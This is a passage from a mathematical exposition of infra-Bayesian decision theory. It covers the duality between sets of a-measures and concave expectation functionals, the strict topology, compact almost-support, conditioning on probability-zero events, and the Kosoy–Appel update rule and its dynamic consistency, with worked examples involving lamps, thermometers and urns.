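The functions fₙ decrease to 0 at every point, but their lower limits stay at 1. The missing condition rules this out by requiring that whenever continuous functions decrease at every point to a continuous function f, their expectations decrease to h(f). Appel states the condition for families in which any two members have a third below both, and calls it *Antiscott continuity*. It reverses the order in *Scott continuity*, a condition from domain theory on increasing families. By Appel's theorem, a concave, monotone functional with h(0) ≥ 0 and Lipschitz constant at most 1 comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it is Antiscott continuous.

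For sequences, the condition is necessary by the following argument. For each a-measure, m(fₙ) decreases to m(f) by the dominated convergence theorem. The infima over n and over the set can be taken in either order, so h(fₙ) decreases to h(f).

We can also prove the converse for the counter. Suppose uniformly bounded functions fₙ converge to f at every number. The functions sup(fₙ, fₙ₊₁, …) decrease to f, so the condition implies that h(f) is at least the upper limit of h(fₙ). The region under the graph of h therefore contains the limits of its bounded, pointwise convergent sequences. By the Krein–Šmulian theorem, a convex region with this property is closed in the weak-* topology that summable sequences define on the bounded functions. Its separating hyperplanes are then defined by summable sequences, which are countably additive measures on the natural numbers.

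The limit must be pointwise. Read literally, Appel's definition uses the greatest lower bound among continuous functions, which makes the condition too strong. On the history space with a lamp, let fₙ be 1 if the lamp stays dark for n steps and 0 otherwise. Every cylinder set contains destinies in which the lamp lights, so no continuous function below all the fₙ can be positive anywhere, and their greatest continuous lower bound is 0. Yet an agent that is certain the lamp never lights gives every fₙ expectation 1, so the literal condition would exclude this ordinary probability distribution. The fₙ decrease pointwise to the indicator of "the lamp never lights", which is discontinuous, so the pointwise condition does not apply to them.

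The condition always holds on a compact space. By *Dini's theorem*, if continuous functions fₙ decrease to a continuous function f at every point of a compact space, they converge uniformly. For any ε > 0, the open sets where fₙ − f < ε grow with n and cover the space, so by compactness one of them is the whole space. Since h is Lipschitz, h(fₙ) converges to h(f). The history space is compact when A and O are finite, so the failure on the natural numbers does not affect the theory in that case.

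### The strict topology

Appel attributes the error to using the wrong topology on the bounded continuous functions. With the uniform norm, too many linear functionals are continuous. The *strict topology* has fewer, and on a Polish space they are exactly the integrals against finite signed measures, so its separating hyperplanes are given by such measures. It is the finest locally convex topology that, on uniformly bounded sets of functions, agrees with uniform convergence on compact sets. A uniformly bounded sequence converges strictly if it converges uniformly on every compact set. The functions fₙ above converge strictly to 0, because compact sets of natural numbers are finite. On a compact space, strict convergence is the same as uniform convergence.

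If beliefs μₙ converge weakly to μ and utilities gₙ converge strictly to g, then the expected utilities μₙ(gₙ) converge to μ(g). By Prokhorov's theorem, for each ε > 0 some compact set K holds all but ε of the probability under every μₙ. On K the utilities converge uniformly, and outside K their common bound keeps the error proportional to ε.

If the utilities do not converge strictly, then for some weakly convergent beliefs, the expected utilities do not converge to the expectation of the limit utility under the limit belief. When convergence is not uniform on a compact set, we can use point masses at places where the error stays large. When the utilities have no common bound, we can put a small but slowly shrinking probability where they are largest in absolute value.

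The strict topology is hard to work with when the space is not compact. Appel notes that sequences may not be enough to test continuity in it, but proves that they are enough to test whether a set of functions is compact.

### Compact almost-support

Continuity in the strict topology also requires continuity along increasing functions. Under complete ignorance about the counter, the worst-case expectation of f is its infimum. This functional comes from the set of all distributions and is continuous along decreasing functions, but not along increasing ones. For example, let gₙ be 1 up to n and 0 afterwards. These functions increase to 1, but each has infimum 0. Continuity along decreasing functions guarantees that a set of a-measures exists, and continuity along increasing functions limits how large that set can be. For credal sets, continuity along increasing functions is equivalent to the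 requirement that Denis and colleagues place on losses that decrease to 0.

A functional h has *compact almost-support* if, for every ε > 0 and every bound c, there is a compact set K such that h(f) and h(g) differ by at most ε whenever f and g agree on K and have absolute values at most c. For a credal set, this amounts to tightness. For example, if K has probability at least 0.99 under every measure in the set and c = 1, changing a utility outside K changes its worst-case expectation by at most 0.02.

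Appel proves that, for the functionals in his theorem, compact almost-support is equivalent to continuity in the strict topology. It is also equivalent to the existence of a set of a-measures whose minimal members with b below any fixed bound have compact closure. The proof that compact almost-support implies continuity is short. If fₙ converges strictly to f, then for large n we can change fₙ slightly so that it agrees with f on K. The Lipschitz condition bounds the effect of this change on h(fₙ), and compact almost-support bounds the remaining difference from h(f).

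Compact almost-support also repairs the original proof directly. Suppose φ is linear and φ(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Choose K for the bound c and ε = 1, and let f have values in [0, 1] and vanish on K. Then −cf agrees with 0 on K, so h(−cf) ≥ h(0) − 1 ≥ −1, and therefore φ(f) ≤ (b + 1)/c. Since c can be arbitrarily large, compact sets account for all but an arbitrarily small part of φ, which makes φ integration against a countably additive measure. The December 2020 definition already included a stronger form of compact almost-support, so its duality theorem was true even though the published proof did not establish it.

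The earlier form used one compact set for all bounds c, which excludes some reasonable hypotheses. Suppose the counter may show any number n, but a reading of n comes with a secured utility of n. Then h(f) is the infimum of f(n) + n. If |f| ≤ c, readings above 2c can't be the worst case, because f(0) ≤ c and f(n) + n > c for n > 2c. So the finite set of numbers up to 2c works for every ε. But no finite set works for all c when ε < 1. If we change f from 0 to −M at a single number n outside the set, h falls by M − n, and the ratio of this fall to M approaches 1 as M grows.

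### Prokhorov's theorem for infradistributions

Infradistributions hₙ converge to h if hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f. According to Appel, the corrected infra-KR metric gives the same convergence and makes the space of these functionals Polish whenever X is. This result and the next one assume that Lipschitz constants are at most 1. Without such a bound, the space can fail to be compact even if X has only one point. For example, the functions c ↦ min(kc, 1) for k = 1, 2, 3, … are normalised, concave and monotone, but they have no continuous limit as k grows.

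By Appel's version of Prokhorov's theorem, a set of infradistributions is compact exactly when it is closed and its members share compact almost-supports, meaning that for each ε and c, one compact set K works for all of them. If the functionals are not normalised, the values h(0) must also be bounded above. If X is compact, we can take K = X, so all infradistributions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 form a compact space.

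For example, the secured utility for a reading of n could be kn instead of n. For utilities between −1 and 1, only readings up to 2/k can then matter. If k is at least 0.1, the numbers up to 20 are enough for every hypothesis, and similar finite sets work for other bounds c. These hypotheses and their limit for large k, which is certainty that the reading is 0, form a compact set. If k can be arbitrarily close to 0, no finite set is enough for every hypothesis, and the hypotheses approach complete ignorance, which lacks compact almost-support.

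The theorem also simplifies the conditions on the infrakernels used in infinite products. An infrakernel K is continuous and bounded exactly when K(x)(f) is continuous in x for each f, the values K(x)(0) are bounded, and the infradistributions K(x) share compact almost-supports as x ranges over any compact set. Appel's proof of the Prokhorov theorem does not work for infradistributions defined only on utilities in [0, 1], and some of the equivalences for compact almost-support also fail for these infradistributions.

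### What finitely additive measures would change

Another way to repair the duality is to keep the first list of conditions and allow measures that are only finitely additive. The lower limit can then be represented as the lowest expectation over all finitely additive probabilities on the natural numbers that give every finite set probability 0. This change also makes the original proof with the uniform norm work on every Polish space, because every positive linear functional on the bounded continuous functions is integration against a finitely additive measure.

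Kosoy and Appel had considered such measures for a different purpose. Infradistributions assign expectations only to continuous functions, so an agent can't evaluate or update on an event such as "the lamp lights infinitely often". If we define h on all bounded measurable functions instead, the duality leads to finitely additive measures. Kosoy and Appel thought this could probably be done but expected complications throughout the proofs and did not pursue it.

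Finite additivity would bring considerable gains for decision theory. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) prove, assuming only that losses are bounded below, that every decision problem has a minimax rule and a least favourable prior, and that every minimax rule is a Bayesian best response to that prior. The theorem needs no compactness or continuity, and it needs no measurability conditions because every finitely additive probability extends to all subsets.

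In their main example, a forecaster gives a probability to an event and to its complement, and pays an extra penalty for each forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. As the forecast for the event approaches 1/2 from below, the loss approaches 1.5 if the event occurs and 0.5 if it does not. No forecast attains this pair of losses, because the penalties change at exactly 1/2. A finitely additive probability over forecasts can attain it by giving every interval (1/2 − ε, 1/2) probability 1. No countably additive probability can do this, since these intervals have no common point.

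One drawback is that the order of integration matters more. In the earlier game, where the agent wins by naming the larger number, let both players use finitely additive probabilities that give each number probability 0. The agent then wins with probability 1 if the opponent's number is held fixed, but with probability 0 if its own number is held fixed. Schervish and colleagues average over the agent's randomisation first, which makes both the maximin value and the exchanged value 1. If we averaged over the opponent's first, both would be 0. The theorem guarantees that the two values are equal, but in this game what they equal depends on the order chosen by convention. Another drawback is that the expectations of bounded losses no longer determine those of unbounded losses.

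For a learning agent, the more serious problem is that the probabilities of finite histories no longer determine a belief. The earlier agent gets 1 − 1/n if it first presses R on its n-th press, and 0 if it never does. If it could draw n from a finitely additive probability that gives each number probability 0, its expected utility would be 1, which no ordinary policy attains. But the probability that it presses R within the first n steps would be 0 for every n, so every cylinder set would have the same probability as under the policy "never R", whose utility is 0. No finite amount of data could distinguish the two policies, although their expected utilities are as far apart as possible.

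When A and O are finite and utilities are continuous, allowing finitely additive measures yields no new expectation functionals. Integration against such a measure is a continuous linear functional on C(X), so by the Riesz–Markov theorem some countably additive measure gives the same expectation as the original for every continuous utility.

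## Conditioning, updating and events of probability zero

An agent has to revise its expectations whenever it observes something. If it has a single belief and has observed a finite history of positive probability, it can do this by dividing by that probability. The division is undefined if the history had probability zero. It is also not enough for an agent with a set of beliefs, because those beliefs can assign different probabilities to the same history.

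### Conditioning on a finite history

Let v be a finite history with positive probability μ(v) under a belief μ. The conditional probability of an event E given v is the probability that E occurs and the destiny begins with v, divided by μ(v). In the earlier table for μ₁, L1 has probability 0.4 and L1 L1 has probability 0.32, so the conditional probability of a second L1 is 0.8.

The cylinder set of v is clopen, so if f is continuous, the function that equals f on this set and 0 elsewhere is also continuous. The conditional belief therefore varies continuously with μ in the weak topology as long as μ(v) is positive. This fails where μ(v) is zero. Suppose that under μₙ the lamp lights at step 0 with probability 1/n, and otherwise never lights. If it lights at step 0, it then stays lit forever when n is even and goes dark forever when n is odd. The beliefs μₙ converge weakly to "the lamp never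 lights", but their conditional beliefs after a first light keep alternating. Conditioning is therefore discontinuous at the limit, no matter how we define the limit's conditional belief after a first light.

### Histories that the agent's own policy rules out

Under "always L", the history R1 has probability zero. An agent considering a switch to R still needs to predict what R would do, and the interaction measure doesn't contain this information. Suppose L works the same way in two environments, but R lights the lamp half the time in one and destroys it in the other. "Always L" then produces the same distribution over destinies in both.

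Specifying environments as kernels avoids the problem, because a kernel also covers the histories and actions that the policy never produces. In μ₁, R lights the lamp with probability 0.5 whatever the policy. A mixture of environments can be updated in the same way. The environment part of R1 is 0.5 in μ₁ and 0.8 in μ₂, so an agent that starts with equal weights gives μ₁ a weight of 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38, after R1.

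Kernels don't make the posterior weights well defined if every hypothesis in the mixture gives the history probability zero. Suppose every hypothesis gives probability zero to the lamp lighting at step 0, and it lights. Each hypothesis still gives a prediction for step 1, but the posterior weights are undefined because Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

### Regular conditional distributions

Every exact reading of a continuous thermometer has probability zero, although one of them always occurs. Suppose the true temperature is normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and the thermometer adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. After a reading of 22.5, Bayes' rule for densities gives a normal distribution for the true temperature, with mean 22 and variance 0.8. We need a definition that covers all readings together to say in what sense this distribution is correct.

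Let x be the reading and y the true temperature. A *regular conditional distribution* of y given x is a kernel k that assigns a distribution of y to each x, such that for all events B and C,

P(x ∈ B and y ∈ C) = ∫_B k(x)(C) dP_X(x),

where P_X is the distribution of x alone. Splitting a joint distribution into P_X and k is called *disintegration*. It reverses the construction that builds a joint distribution from a kernel.

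The definition also lets us condition on a whole destiny. The agent that uses Laplace's rule has a uniform prior on [0, 1] for the lamp's probability p. Given a destiny under "always L", the conditional distribution of p puts all its probability on the long-run share of lights. The destinies in which this share doesn't converge have total probability zero, so we can choose any conditional distribution of p for them.

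#### Why standard Borel spaces are enough

If y takes values in a standard Borel space, we can encode it as an infinite string of bits. For each finite string s, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a function of x that serves as the conditional probability that the code begins with s. For each x, these numbers should be consistent; for example, the number for s should be the sum of the numbers for s0 and s1. Each such condition can fail only on a set of x with probability zero, and there are countably many conditions, so the numbers are consistent for almost every x. The extension theorem then turns them into a measure on infinite strings of bits. For almost every x, this measure gives probability 1 to the strings that encode some value of y.

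On other spaces, a regular conditional distribution may not exist. Let S be one of the disjoint pieces of [0, 1] described earlier, each of which meets every Borel set of positive length. Draw x uniformly from [0, 1], and extend the uniform distribution to include S as an event, so that x lies in both S and B with probability half the length of B, for every Borel set B. For almost every x, a regular conditional distribution given x would have to assign S probability 1/2. It would also have to put all its probability on x itself, which would make the probability of S either 0 or 1, so no such distribution exists.

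#### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Any two regular conditional distributions of y given x agree except on a set of x values with probability zero. So if a particular value of x has probability zero, we can change the conditional distribution at that value and still satisfy the definition.

Suppose two independent thermometers have readings x and y distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that the readings are equal. The value it should expect for x depends on how we condition on this event. If we condition on the difference x − y and set it to 0, x is uniformly distributed and has mean 1/2. If we condition on the ratio x/y and set it to 1, x has density 2x and mean 2/3. The results differ because the first method approximates the event by a band of constant width around the line x = y, while the second uses a band that narrows towards 0.

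The classical version of this *Borel–Kolmogorov paradox* concerns a uniformly distributed point on a sphere. Given that the point lies on a particular great circle through the poles, conditioning on longitude gives a probability of 1/2 that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. If we tilt the coordinates so that the same circle has latitude zero, and condition on the new latitude, the probability of the same event is 1/3.

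Both calculations for the thermometers are correct. A conditional distribution depends on the variable we condition on, and we can express equal readings as x − y = 0 or as x/y = 1. Requiring continuity doesn't help us choose between them, because each conditional distribution varies continuously with its own variable. A real instrument determines which to use, because it detects an event of positive probability. If it detects that the readings differ by less than 0.001, the mean is close to 1/2, as when we condition on the difference. If it detects that they differ by less than 0.1%, the mean is close to 2/3, as when we condition on x/y.

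### Learning in the limit

Suppose an agent that always presses L gives μ₁ and μ₂ equal weight and expects a light with probability 0.65. A light raises the weight of μ₁ from 0.5 to 0.615, and a dark step lowers it to 0.286. The probability-weighted average of these two values is again 0.5. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*, and by Doob's theorem every bounded martingale converges with probability 1.

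For any event E, the conditional probability of E given the first n steps is a bounded martingale. With probability 1, it converges to 1 if E occurs and to 0 if it doesn't. This holds even for events that no finite history can confirm or rule out, such as "in the long run the lamp lights 80% of the time". For the agent above, the conditional probability of this event is the weight of μ₁, so the agent eventually identifies the lamp.

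An agent's posterior can converge without the agent learning the whole truth about its environment. If a third environment differs from μ₁ only in its response to R, an agent that always presses L never observes what R does, so the relative weights of μ₁ and the third environment never change.

#### When predictions merge

A belief Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a belief P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In that case, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem as stated in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, the total variation distance between the conditional distributions of P and Q over the whole future converges to zero with probability 1 under Q. If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, this happens with probability 1 under both.

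For the proof, let Z be the density of Q relative to P, and let Zₙ be the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P give to the first n steps. Zₙ is the conditional expectation of Z under P, so it converges to Z. After n steps, Q's conditional distribution has density Z/Zₙ relative to P's. The total variation distance between them is the conditional expectation, under P, of the shortfall of this density below 1. The shortfall is at most 1, and it tends to 0 wherever Z is positive, which happens with probability 1 under Q. A version of the dominated convergence theorem for conditional expectations then gives the result.

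The two lamps have different long-run frequencies, so their futures are at total variation distance 1. If μ₁ has weight w in the mixture of μ₁ and μ₂, the mixture's prediction is therefore at distance 1 − w from that of μ₁. For the equal mixture, this distance is 0.5 at the start and about 0.009 after ten lights in a row.

Suppose the agent has a uniform prior over p instead of the mixture, and the true probability is 0.8. After 80 lights in 100 steps, it predicts the next light with probability 81/102, or about 0.794, and its predictions for any fixed number of future steps converge to the true ones. But it always assigns probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.8, which has true probability 1, so the total variation distance over the whole future stays at 1. The agent therefore learns in the weak topology but not in total variation. Weak convergence is enough for a continuous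 utility with a fixed discount factor.

In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe absolute continuity as agreement about which events are possible. They note that Kalai and Lehrer used the theorem to conclude that players in a repeated game eventually agree about future play. The assumption is stronger than it may sound, because the agreement has to extend to events in the infinite future. The agent with the uniform prior gives every finite history of the lamp positive probability, but this isn't enough for absolute continuity.

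Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves a version without assuming a true distribution. At every step, two forecasters issue probabilities for the infinite future. Either their forecasts converge in total variation, or at least one forecaster is discredited, meaning that someone betting at that forecaster's odds could get infinitely rich while risking only an initial stake. For example, a gambler who is certain that p = 0.8 could bet against the agent with the uniform prior. If 80% of the steps are lit, the gambler's money grows about tenfold in 100 steps and a hundredfold in 10,000, even though the agent's forecasts are nearly right by then.

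### The infra-Bayesian update

An agent with a set of beliefs has a worst-case expectation h(f) for each continuous utility f. Suppose it makes an observation whose likelihood is L(x) at each point x. To revise h, Kosoy and Appel also need a function g, which gives the utility that the agent would get if it had not made the observation. The updated expectation is

h′(f) = [h(Lf + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)] / [h(L + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)].

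The function Lf + (1−L)g is close to f where the observation was likely and close to g where it was unlikely. The subtraction and division ensure that h′ assigns 0 to the constant 0 and 1 to the constant 1. If h is the expectation under a single distribution, the terms with g cancel and the formula is Bayes' rule.

L must be continuous because h is defined only on continuous functions. If an event E is clopen, we can use its indicator function as L. This covers every finite history when A and O are finite. The event "the reading is at least 30 degrees" has a discontinuous indicator, so we have to replace the indicator with a continuous function, such as a likelihood that rises from 0 at 29.9 degrees to 1 at 30.1. Kosoy and Appel derive the general formula from the clopen case. They add a variable that records whether the agent made the observation, which happens with probability L(x) at x,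 and then update on the clopen event that it did.

#### Two measures that disagree about the event

Suppose the agent's set contains two measures and their mixtures. Under the first measure, E has probability 0.9 and the expected utility given E is 0.4. Under the second, E has probability 0.1 and the expected utility given E is 0.8.

With g = 0, the worst-case expectation of the function that equals f on E and 0 elsewhere is the smaller of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The lowest probability of E is 0.1, so the updated expectation is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8.

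With g = 1, we add the probability that E doesn't occur, which gives 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46 and 0.08 + 0.9 = 0.98. The smaller value is 0.46. The smaller value is 0.1 when f = 0 and 1 when f = 1, so the updated expectation is (0.46 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.4.

If g = 0, missing E is the worst possible outcome, so the worst case is the measure that makes E unlikely. If g = 1, missing E is the best possible outcome, and the worst case is the measure that makes E likely. The corresponding a-measures show the same thing:

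| Measure before the update | After the update with g = 0 | Expectation | After the update with g = 1 | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(E) = 0.9, utility 0.4 given E | mass 9, b = 0 | 3.6 | mass 1, b = 0 | 0.4 |
| P(E) = 0.1, utility 0.8 given E | mass 1, b = 0 | 0.8 | mass 1/9, b = 8/9 | 0.98 |

The update keeps the part of each measure inside E and adds the utility expected outside E to the secured utility b. It then subtracts the same constant from every b and rescales all the measures and b terms by the same factor. The a-measures therefore retain the relative probabilities that the original measures assigned to E. A credal set could not represent these differences, because all its members have mass 1 and b = 0.

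*Full Bayesian updating*, which updates each measure separately by Bayes' rule, would also give a worst case of 0.4 here, but only by coincidence. If the second measure's utility given E were 0.2, full Bayesian updating would give 0.2, while the update with g = 1 would still give 0.4.

#### Plans that survive an observation

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still wants to follow its best plan after an observation that the plan provided for. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show how full Bayesian updating violates this. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest red or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent's measures give red a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, the agent bets 1 on black or on red. A yellow ball pays 0 in one version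 of the problem and 1 in the other, whichever bet the agent planned.

| Yellow pays | Bet | Worst case before the draw | After "not yellow", full Bayesian | After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | black | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.571 |
| 0 | red | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 1 | black | 0.583 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 1 | red | 0.667 | 0.429 | 0.556 |

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together certainly make up two thirds of the urn. Full Bayesian updating makes it switch to black, which lowers its guarantee from 0.667 to 0.583. The infra-Bayesian update, with g equal to yellow's payoff, keeps the original preference in both versions.

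This holds in general. For fixed L and g, h′(f) is an increasing affine function of h(Lf + (1−L)g). If g is the utility the agent would get if the observation did not occur, then h(Lf + (1−L)g) is the value of the whole plan as judged in advance. The updated agent therefore ranks continuations as it did before the observation. In Kosoy and Appel's version for policies, g is the utility function itself, and the agent keeps track of its policy on the histories that did not occur. They regard this as a theoretical standard that real agents don't meet.

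Hanany and Klibanoff restore consistency differently, by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the measures. The choice of measures must depend on the decision problem. To show this, they add a third option that pays 19/36 on both black and red. To preserve the original plans, every updated measure must give black a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow pays 0, and at most 17/36 if yellow pays 1. No set of measures satisfies both conditions.

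Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, defends full Bayesian updating, arguing that preferences given E should not depend on what would have happened outside E, and that a cautious agent should not discard a measure until it is sure the measure is false. If every measure gives E positive probability, one axiom singles out the rule. If the agent is indifferent, given E, between a bet and a sure amount c, it must also be indifferent in advance between c and a contract that gives the bet if E occurs and c if it doesn't. In effect, each bet gets its own g, equal to the bet's conditional value. In the urn, g is 4/9 for black and 3/7 for red. The agent's preference can reverse because it compares the two bets under different assumptions about yellow. For an agent that evaluates whole policies, the loss from 0.667 to 0.583 seems to matter more than independence from what didn't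 happen.

#### The rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler

In 1993, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described updating with a fixed outcome outside the event, as Pires explains, though they formulated it for preferences, without a-measures. They favoured the best prize as the fixed outcome, which corresponds to g = 1, because a pessimistic agent would then be disappointed that E occurred. For beliefs that can also be represented by a single non-additive probability, this amounts to *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the measures that gave E the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to them.

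The two rules can differ for other sets of measures. Suppose a set contains two measures. The first assigns E probability 0.9 and has expected utility 0.4 given E, while the second assigns E probability 0.8 and has expected utility 0 given E. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the first measure, so the updated expectation is 0.4. Under the other rule with g = 1, the worst case before rescaling is 0.2, from the second measure, and the updated expectation is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.11.

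Neither full Bayesian nor maximum-likelihood updating is dynamically consistent in both versions of the urn problem. Maximum-likelihood updating makes the agent prefer red even when yellow pays 0. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes a rule that includes both as special cases. Under this rule, the agent gives up the conditional beliefs in which it has less confidence.

Kosoy and Appel likewise prefer g = 1 to g = 0 for an agent that doesn't care what happens outside the event, because with g = 0 the measures that assigned the observation the lowest probability tend to determine the agent's decisions.

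#### When renormalisation fails

The denominator in the update is the amount by which utility inside the event E changes the worst case, and the update is undefined if this is zero. With g = 0 and a credal set, the denominator is the lowest probability that any measure gives E. If the second measure in the worked case gave E probability 0 instead of 0.1, the update would fail, even though the other measure makes E likely. With g = 1, the denominator is the highest probability of E, so the update fails only if every measure gives E probability 0. For other values of g, failure means that the agent's choices after E can't affect its worst-case utility.

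The denominator also replaces the probability of the observation when an agent has a prior over several hypotheses. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by its denominator. Suppose the prior gives weight 1/2 to the set from the worked case and 1/2 to a single distribution that gives E probability 0.5. After E, the set has weight 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, if g = 0, but 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, if g = 1. The agent drops any hypothesis whose denominator is zero and continues with the others.

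When a sensor reading is exact, L is the probability of a tiny interval around the reading, so it is very small everywhere. If the credal set is compact, then as the interval shrinks, the update comes to depend only on the measures with the lowest expectation of g, because the observation is too improbable to change which measures are worst overall. If there is only one such measure, the update reduces to Bayes' rule for that measure. If g is constant, all the measures have the same expectation of g, so they all remain relevant.

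### The infra-disintegration theorem

Ordinary disintegration splits any joint distribution on a product of standard Borel spaces into a marginal distribution of x and a kernel from x to y. Kosoy and Appel prove the weaker result that if a joint infradistribution is a semidirect product h ⋉ K, then its update is also a semidirect product h′ ⋉ K′.

For each x, let L_x and g_x be the functions of y that we get from L and g by fixing x. The new kernel K′(x) is K(x) updated with L_x and g_x. To update h, we need two functions of x:

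β(x) = K(x)((1−L_x)g_x) and α(x) = K(x)(L_x + (1−L_x)g_x) − β(x).

Here β(x) is the worst-case utility at x if the agent gets nothing when it makes the observation, and α(x) is the denominator of the update at x. The function h′(f) is h(αf + β), shifted and rescaled so that h′(0) = 0 and h′(1) = 1.

This lets an agent update when it is unsure of its prior. Suppose the prior weight of μ₁ could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, with the rest on μ₂. The agent presses L and sees a light. With g = 0, α is 0.8 for μ₁ and 0.5 for μ₂, and β is 0. The lowest value of h(αf) for the utility "1 if the environment is μ₁" is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Dividing this by the lowest probability of a light, 0.575, gives a new lower probability of μ₁ of about 0.35. With g = 1, the new lower probability is about 0.48.

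The theorem also applies to the lamp with a fixed unknown p if we include p as a variable. The law for p and the observations together is a semidirect product of complete ignorance about p and the ordinary distribution of lights for each p, although the law for the observations alone is not a semidirect product of one-step kernels.

#### Why the update led to Polish spaces

K′(x) is defined only where α(x) is positive, and it may not extend continuously to the edge of that region. Suppose x is a dial setting between 0 and 1. A bell rings with probability x, and if it rings, a lamp lights with probability (1 + sin(1/x))/2. If the bell doesn't ring, the lamp stays dark. The joint distribution of bell and lamp varies continuously with x, even at x = 0, because the probability that the bell rings goes to 0 there. But once the agent has heard the bell, the probability that the lamp lights oscillates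 between 0 and 1 faster and faster as x approaches 0, so K′ has no continuous extension to x = 0.

In Kosoy and Appel's original theory, every infradistribution had to be on a compact space, so after an update they kept the closure of the region where the likelihood was positive. In this example, the closure would add back x = 0, where K′ can't be continuous. The region 0 < x ≤ 1 is Polish, because it is an open subset of [0, 1], but it is not compact. This was one of their reasons for extending the theory to Polish spaces.

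Even on the smaller region, K′ may not be an infrakernel, because an infrakernel needs one Lipschitz bound for all x, and the masses of the updated a-measures, such as the 9 in the table, can grow without limit as α(x) tends to 0. The product h′ ⋉ K′ is still an infradistribution, because h′ gives little weight to the values of x where these masses are large.

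## Which infra-Bayesian results depend on topological assumptions

One way to test whether a result needs topology is to restate it with finitely many actions, observations and steps, and see what is left to prove. A belief is then a finite list of numbers, every utility function is continuous, and weak convergence, KR distance and total variation distance all give the same topology. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them is always best. Closed sets still matter, because even for a single press, the set of probabilities above 0.3 has no smallest member. This problem disappears if the agent stores its belief as a finite list of extreme points.

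### Cutting off the infinite future

Discounting lets us approximate an infinite problem closely with a finite one. Let U be the discounted lamp utility and U_T the sum of its first T terms. On every destiny, U lies between U_T and U_T + γ^T. The same bounds hold after we take expectations, then the infimum over any set of beliefs, then the supremum over policies. Truncation therefore changes each of these values by at most γ^T. If a policy is maximin for the truncated problem, its guarantee in the original problem is within γ^T of the best possible, whatever it does after step T. With γ = 0.99 and the 459 steps found earlier, the error is below 0.01.

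This argument uses no compactness, continuity or closed sets. It also gives no practical algorithm, since 459 steps allow about 10^276 histories.

The argument assumes that the environment responds only to actions the agent has already taken. Suppose instead that a predictor reads the agent's policy. Let n be the number of the first press on which the agent would choose R if the lamp never lit. The lamp lights at step 0 with probability 1 − 1/n, or with probability 0 if the agent would never choose R, and it stays dark from step 1 onwards. Only the first observation affects the utility, so cutting off later rewards does not change it. Yet no policy is best, because moving the first press of R later always raises the probability that the lamp lights.

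Kosoy and Appel exclude such hypotheses by requiring that very late changes to a policy have little effect on the present. Consider a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. Their condition allows a predictor that checks the agent's next 100 choices, but not one that checks all future choices. The condition always holds when there are finitely many steps, so the finite version of the theory does not need to assume it.

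Truncation also can't give exact statements about all horizons at once. For example, no truncated version can distinguish "the lamp lights exactly once" from its weak closure. A distribution lies in the weak closure of a hypothesis if and only if, for every T, some members of the hypothesis match the distribution's first T steps as closely as we like. Truncation therefore uses the weak topology implicitly. It also gives a policy within any chosen positive error of optimal, but we need a limit argument to get a single policy that is exactly optimal.

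The error bound also becomes useless as γ approaches 1. With 459 steps, it rises from 0.01 at γ = 0.99 to 0.955 at γ = 0.9999. A regret bound that covers every horizon avoids this problem. Suppose a learner's expected total reward over the first n steps is at least nV − C√n for every n, where V is the reward per step that it could guarantee if it knew the hypothesis. The discounted utility is a weighted sum of these totals:

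(1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = (1−γ)² Σ γ^(n−1) (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁), summed over n ≥ 1.

Since the square root is concave, the expected discounted utility is at least V − C√(1−γ). For C = 5, the loss is at most 0.5 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.9999. This proof that the agent learns uses only sums. Appel and Kosoy state their bounds for a known horizon T, but note that the *doubling trick*, which restarts the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time, gives comparable bounds for every horizon.

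### The main results

| Result | With finitely many steps | With infinite histories | Does it need topology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule and dynamic consistency | The update preserves the ranking of plans. The proof is algebra. | The likelihood must be continuous, which is automatic for finite histories when A and O are finite. | True without topology |
| Duality between sets and expectations | A hyperplane in finite-dimensional space separates a set from a point outside it. | The hyperplane must come from a countably additive measure. | Needs compactness, or compact almost-support as a substitute |
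| A worst belief for each policy | Every closed set of beliefs has one. | A closed set may have none if observations are unbounded. | Needs compactness only for attained minima |
| A maximin policy | A finite list of deterministic policies has a best member. | Nearly optimal policies always exist, but an exact optimum requires a limit. | Needs compactness |
| Learnability of countable families | A fixed number of steps leaves nothing to learn in the limit. | The proof compares weighted averages of regrets. | True without topology |
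| Translation between forms of hypothesis | The translations are operations on finite trees, although infinite rewards cause trouble. | The event "the agent follows this policy" is closed but not open. | Needs compactness |
| Regret bounds | The published bounds already have a finite horizon. | An infinite class of hypotheses needs finite approximations of known size. | True without topology for finite classes |

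#### Learnability of countable families

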